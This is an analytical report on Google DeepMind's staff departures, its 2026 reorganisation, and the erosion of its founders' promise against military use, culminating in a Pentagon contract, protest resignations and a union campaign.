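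The AlphaFold2 paper has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. They include John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for that work and went to Anthropic in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, left for OpenAI within a day of Jumper's departure.

These figures are weaker evidence of a lost mission than they look. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. All three build commercial AI products, so most of these people were not leaving to avoid product work. Staff also cited higher pay, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. A few resigned over military contracts, which is a separate dispute.

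Zeki also reports that DeepMind is losing ground in language models, because specialists in those and related systems made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. But if two people join for every one who leaves, about 31 of these specialists join for every 19 who leave, so DeepMind probably still has more of them than it did. Meanwhile, it has been gaining ground in robotics and in machine learning for science, which would be surprising if it cared only about its chatbot.

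### The reorganisation of August 2026

Gemini 3 put Google ahead of its rivals in November 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook it again, especially at writing code. Google then missed three release dates for its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. In April 2026 Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, told hundreds of employees that DeepMind had to move faster, according to Cai's Reuters story *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, which is based on interviews with seven people.

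On 5 August Pichai and Hassabis told the staff that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day management. According to their memos, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis becomes chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continues to lead Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, takes over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and nobody succeeds Hassabis as chief executive. Kavukcuoglu is in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app.

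Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for "the big picture" because he felt AGI was close. He also wrote, with evident pride, "We've become the AI engine room of Google." Kavukcuoglu wrote in his own memo, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, that the mission of building AI responsibly to benefit humanity "does not change". He added that his main focus was the clearest possible path to delivering the Gemini roadmap.

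Three engineers saw the change as a loss of independence and a transfer of power to California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One of them called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Google denied that power was moving. A spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

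Google's denial does not address all of the engineers' concerns, because researchers can be free to choose their experiments while someone in California decides the lab's purpose. Google told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions. At a staff meeting the day after the announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that several non-technical teams were moving from DeepMind to Google, two people told Cai. Google did not answer Reuters' questions about the structural changes.

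But the August reorganisation mostly added titles to an arrangement that already existed. Five people told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing the development of Google's models for more than a year. Hassabis likewise wrote in his memo that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". Pichai had also made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect in 2025, with the job of putting Gemini into products across the company.

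Dean left on the same day. He and Sanjay Ghemawat, another veteran Google engineer, founded Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. A public benefit corporation is an American legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Dean told The New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest.

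Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, although five years earlier it had refused to let DeepMind become something similar. It probably treated them differently because Dean was starting a new company, while letting DeepMind go would have deprived Google of its main source of AI research. Some staff under Dean and other departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to their projects.

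### After the reorganisation

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). Hassabis replied that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

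That same month Kavukcuoglu told a conference that Gemini 4 was nearly ready, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*. By December it was among the strongest publicly available models. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu may have agreed, because someone can favour a slowdown that binds every company and still see no point in Google slowing down alone. But Pichai had told the lab to "accelerate" in his August memo, and Kavukcuoglu was now responsible for doing so. If Hassabis wanted to delay a model, he would have to persuade either Kavukcuoglu or Pichai.

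Research outside the main Gemini models has continued. In October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presented a system that generates simulated worlds people can explore in real time. Gemini models help to steer it, so even this project is not entirely separate from the main product.

### Is building Gemini a departure from the mission?

AlphaFold is the best evidence that Google's ownership served DeepMind's purpose. DeepMind spent years on it with no obvious product in mind, and more than two million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold2. Axios, drawing on Mallaby's biography, argues that Google's cash let the lab's scientists do such work without worrying much about revenue. But AlphaFold2 dates from 2020, so it is better evidence about the years before the merger than about the years since.

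DeepMind has also kept working on safety. It published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and has since revised it. The framework sets out "critical capability levels", points at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack. DeepMind tests whether its models are approaching these levels and plans safeguards accordingly. In April 2025, the month of the Financial Times report on secrecy, it published a long paper, co-written by Legg, on the technical problems of making AGI safe. This is real work on the problem that worried the founders in 2010. But Google wrote the framework's rules for itself and can rewrite them, and the missing model card shows how a safety commitment can go unmet when a release is urgent.

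Gemini is arguably closer to the founders' original goal than AlphaFold was. They set out to build general intelligence. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of molecules, while Gemini can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. If large models like Gemini lead to AGI, as Kavukcuoglu assumes in his memo, a scientist who moves from proteins to Gemini is now working on the first half of the founders' plan, solving intelligence, instead of the second half, using it to solve everything else.

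Such models are also extremely expensive, and even an independent DeepMind would probably have had to sell products to pay for them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Google's profits may have let the lab be more patient than its rivals. Before he stepped aside, Hassabis told Axios that he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money. OpenAI was already testing advertisements at the time.

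This argument is convincing on why DeepMind needs products, but less so on who should choose the research. According to Reuters, Hassabis had worked against some projects that might have brought Alphabet new revenue, though his allies at Google deny that he neglected the business. Kavukcuoglu is seen inside Google as more attuned to commercial needs. DeepMind and Google's cloud business, which rents computing power to customers, have been competing for the company's scarce AI chips. Senior cloud leaders expect Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease the tension.

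## What happened to the promise against military use?

The ban on military use is the easiest of the founders' 2014 conditions to check against what Google later did, because Google has sold AI to armed forces. The ethics agreement covers AGI, which nobody has built yet.

Hassabis has said that the sale agreement ruled out "military or intelligence purposes" for any technology DeepMind produced. The remark appears in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, an essay by Alex Turner, who was a research scientist at DeepMind until June 2026.

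That wording rules out much more than weapons, including an army's use of a DeepMind model to plan truck deliveries. But the text of the clause is secret, like the rest of the sale agreement, and it is unclear who could enforce it. If it was a term of the contract, the obvious people to complain about a breach were the sellers, including Hassabis, who would have had to challenge his own employer.

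### Project Maven and the AI Principles

The first public fight over military AI at Google was about the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. DeepMind was not directly involved. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the project in 2018, and Google said it would not seek further work on it.

Google then published its AI Principles, which ruled out AI for weapons mainly meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Because of these rules, Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later that year, according to Turner's longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).

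The Principles were public and applied to the whole company, which made them easier to invoke than a clause in a secret contract. But they were narrower than the promise Hassabis described, because Google could still sell software to armies for logistics or cybersecurity.

Also in 2018, DeepMind signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision. Hassabis, Legg and Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, also signed as individuals, so they would still be bound by the pledge if Google rewrote its own Principles.

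### Project Nimbus and the letter of 2024

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting down the service or denying it to particular government bodies. Training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Google's tools for detecting faces and tracking objects were available to Israeli ministries, including the defence ministry.

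Google has said the work is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". That may be what Google intended, but a supplier that has signed away its right to refuse a customer can do little if the customer intends a different use.

Google agreed to the founders' condition when DeepMind was a research lab with nothing to sell. The 2023 merger made the condition much more expensive to keep, because DeepMind was then building Gemini, and a ban on military use of its technology would have kept Google's cloud business from selling its best AI models to any army.

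TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop AI Military Contracts* (2024) reports that nearly 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter that year asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations and create a new governance body to keep DeepMind's technology away from military customers. Ten years after the sale, staff were again asking for the sort of oversight that the founders thought they had negotiated, but Google kept the contracts.

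### Google removes the pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition in AI and called for companies and governments to work together on national security (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The new Principles call for human oversight, testing and respect for international law and human rights.

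Hassabis argued that Google needed "to work with governments" so that democratic values would prevail. In a later interview he said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the new text omits the 2018 list of things that Google would not do. He might have meant that Google's values were the same and only the world had changed.

Google now asks whether the benefits of a project "substantially outweigh" the harms. Turner objects in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that this is not a principle, because a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. He has a point, because an employee could have used the old list to show that a contract broke it. It is much harder to show that a contract's benefits don't substantially outweigh its harms, especially when a senior manager makes that judgment.

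In May 2025, less than four months after the change, Google Cloud said that customers could use Gemini on systems cleared for secret and top secret work.

### The Pentagon agreement

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's existing contract limited the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in February the company refused to remove those limits. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic sued, and a judge later called the label "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

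OpenAI announced a deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said its contract protected the same limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned on "principle". xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms.

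Google signed a contract with the Pentagon in late April. The contract is not public, and the main account of it comes from The Information, which cited one unnamed person. The Pentagon may use Google's AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides agree that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in TokenFeed's *Google gives the Pentagon its AI with a polite note attached*. Turner wrote at the time that Google had also promised to modify its safety filters at the government's request.

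If this account is right, the limits state what both sides expect, but Google cannot enforce them. If Gemini ranked targets for an air strike and an officer approved each one after a few seconds, that approval would be a form of human oversight, and the Pentagon would decide whether it was appropriate. The word "domestic" also excludes everyone who lives outside the United States.

The Pentagon still has to obey American law, but that law does not ban autonomous weapons, and Turner points out that Congress did not write the surveillance laws with AI in mind. The government can legally collect a great deal of information about people that would once have taken too many analysts to read.

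Google may also never find out how the Pentagon uses Gemini. Classified networks have no connection to Google's data centres, so Turner guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's system and cannot see what passes through them. He writes that even Anthropic's chief executive does not know what part, if any, its model Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider told The New York Times that the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supplying AI for national security. She said Google still supported a "private and public sector consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, and against autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight". Her statement is close to the reported wording of the contract and has the same weakness. Google also told the BBC that it checks public-sector contracts against its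 AI Principles and gives employees ways to raise concerns.

Those checks do sometimes stop a project. Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, and Turner credits the company for this. But reviewers could see what the drones were for, and they have much less to review when an agreement covers every lawful purpose.

### The attempt to stop the deal

Turner had spent about two months trying to prevent the agreement. He thought Google would ignore a hundred ordinary engineers but might listen to Dean, by then its chief scientist and one of the leaders of Gemini. About 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to act. In March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. His support made some Pentagon officials warier of relying on Google.

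Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for the terms on which Google could sell AI to governments. It allowed uses such as missile defence but prohibited autonomous targeting without human control. A seven-member review body, chosen by the chief scientist, would advise on contracts. Google could overrule it, but would have to disclose this to its AI staff in a yearly report. The cloud business would get two of the seats, and the body could delay a deal by no more than ten days.

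These demands were modest compared with the 3-3-3 board, because Pichai would have kept the final decision. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but told him not to expect an answer for months. Throughout March, senior managers had assured Turner that Google would not accept "all lawful use" terms.

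On 27 April employees sent Pichai an open letter asking him to refuse classified military work. "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power", they wrote, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The letter initially had more than 580 signatures, and later reports put the total above 600. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

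Google signed anyway and did not announce the deal to its staff. Turner heard about it at 11:45 p.m. in a group chat.

The 2018 protest had worked, but this one failed because it was much smaller and Google's position had changed. In 2018 the Pentagon was not threatening to blacklist companies that turned it down. By April 2026 Google had seen what happened to Anthropic, and it knew that its other rivals would take the work.

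### Resignations

Turner left on 9 June and did not join another AI company. He wrote that he "just couldn't do any more work" once Google had signed, and that DeepMind had broken its founding promise. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, resigned over the same deal and told colleagues that his departure had become "unavoidable", according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026).

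Dean left Google in August, on the day of the reorganisation. Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had now honoured the 2018 pledge, though he acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had been working on routing electricity more efficiently, stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal. She used sick leave and holiday before formally leaving on 20 October. She objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her as saying that such technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". She worried in particular that people cannot properly oversee a system that picks targets within seconds.

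But her reasons for leaving went beyond the military. In her farewell letter she wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would have "a net positive impact on society", so she would probably have left eventually even if Google had turned the Pentagon down.

Liguori had spent months raising Project Nimbus inside the company, and a senior manager had refused even to let her team discuss it in a meeting. She then criticised the company in public, although DeepMind's employment contracts forbade staff to disparage it for the rest of their lives. She won a concession in early November, when a Google executive told British staff, according to Breese, that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees.

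These are only a few people in a lab that employs thousands. The BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total.

### The union campaign

Other employees stayed and tried to unionise. Their campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped the weapons pledge. On 5 May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said the workers were seeking "an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military", according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

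The organisers reported a vote of 98% in favour, but only CWU members took part, according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Workers in UK Launch Union Bid Over Military AI Deals*. The result is therefore very weak evidence of what the rest of the staff want. Google told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize".

On 20 May Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The talks produced no agreement, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot if it finds enough support.

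Their application covers roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) gives 1,200, apparently counting the whole London office. The ballot had not taken place when Steinhorn's article came out on 1 December. Google says it has "acted in good faith from the outset" and has listened to employees on both sides.

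Winning the ballot would not give staff a say over military contracts. DeepMind's managers argue that the union could negotiate only about matters like holiday and hours, and they seem to be right about the legal minimum. A union recognised through the committee can insist on bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, but it needs the employer's agreement to bargain over anything else. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. To win it, they would have to rely on the threat that researchers whom Google can't easily replace would leave.

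### Did a seat at the table protect the promise?

After Google refused DeepMind independence, Hassabis had concluded that trust and a "seat at the table" would do more for safety than a board. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, disputed this in an essay, "Trust is not Governance". According to Turner, he and Kirsch independently concluded that if the seat were worth what Hassabis says, it should have produced more than this contract. Kirsch resigned in October and told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for using AI safely in military and classified settings.

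Hassabis has said that a governance board would probably fail to do the right thing "when it came to the crunch". Turner agrees but thinks the same is true of a person with a say in the company's decisions, who also has shares in the company, friends among its executives and a reputation tied to its success. Rules can at least require a board to record and explain its decisions. Nobody outside the discussions knows what Hassabis said about the Pentagon deal, or whether he said anything.

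Hassabis may have prevented something worse, as Turner allows, though Turner thinks the terms were already close to the worst he could imagine. The larger problem for Hassabis is that he had defended dropping the weapons ban more than a year before Google signed. There is no public sign that he fought for the 2014 promise and lost. He seems to have changed his mind, and if so, his say in Google's decisions could not protect the promise.

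He could answer that he was right to change the promise. The founders made their demand in 2014, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before China became a serious rival in AI. Someone who opposed all military work then might reasonably think now that democracies need good AI for defence. This is a decent argument for revising the promise, but it doesn't require a contract that allows every lawful purpose. Turner's proposal would have let Google help with missile defence and still refuse other work. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing had changed.

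Hassabis could also point out that independence would not have kept governments away. The Pentagon punished Anthropic, which has no parent company, and signed an agreement with OpenAI, which has a nonprofit parent. An independent DeepMind that relied on Google for money and computers might have faced pressure from both Google and Washington, and Google might have kept the right to sell its models to the military anyway.

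Anthropic's refusal shows that a lab could say no if it accepted the consequences, but Anthropic's leaders were risking only their own company. Google had antitrust cases to settle with the American government and many other contracts to protect, so Hassabis would have had to persuade Pichai to risk all of that for a promise made to a much smaller company twelve years earlier.
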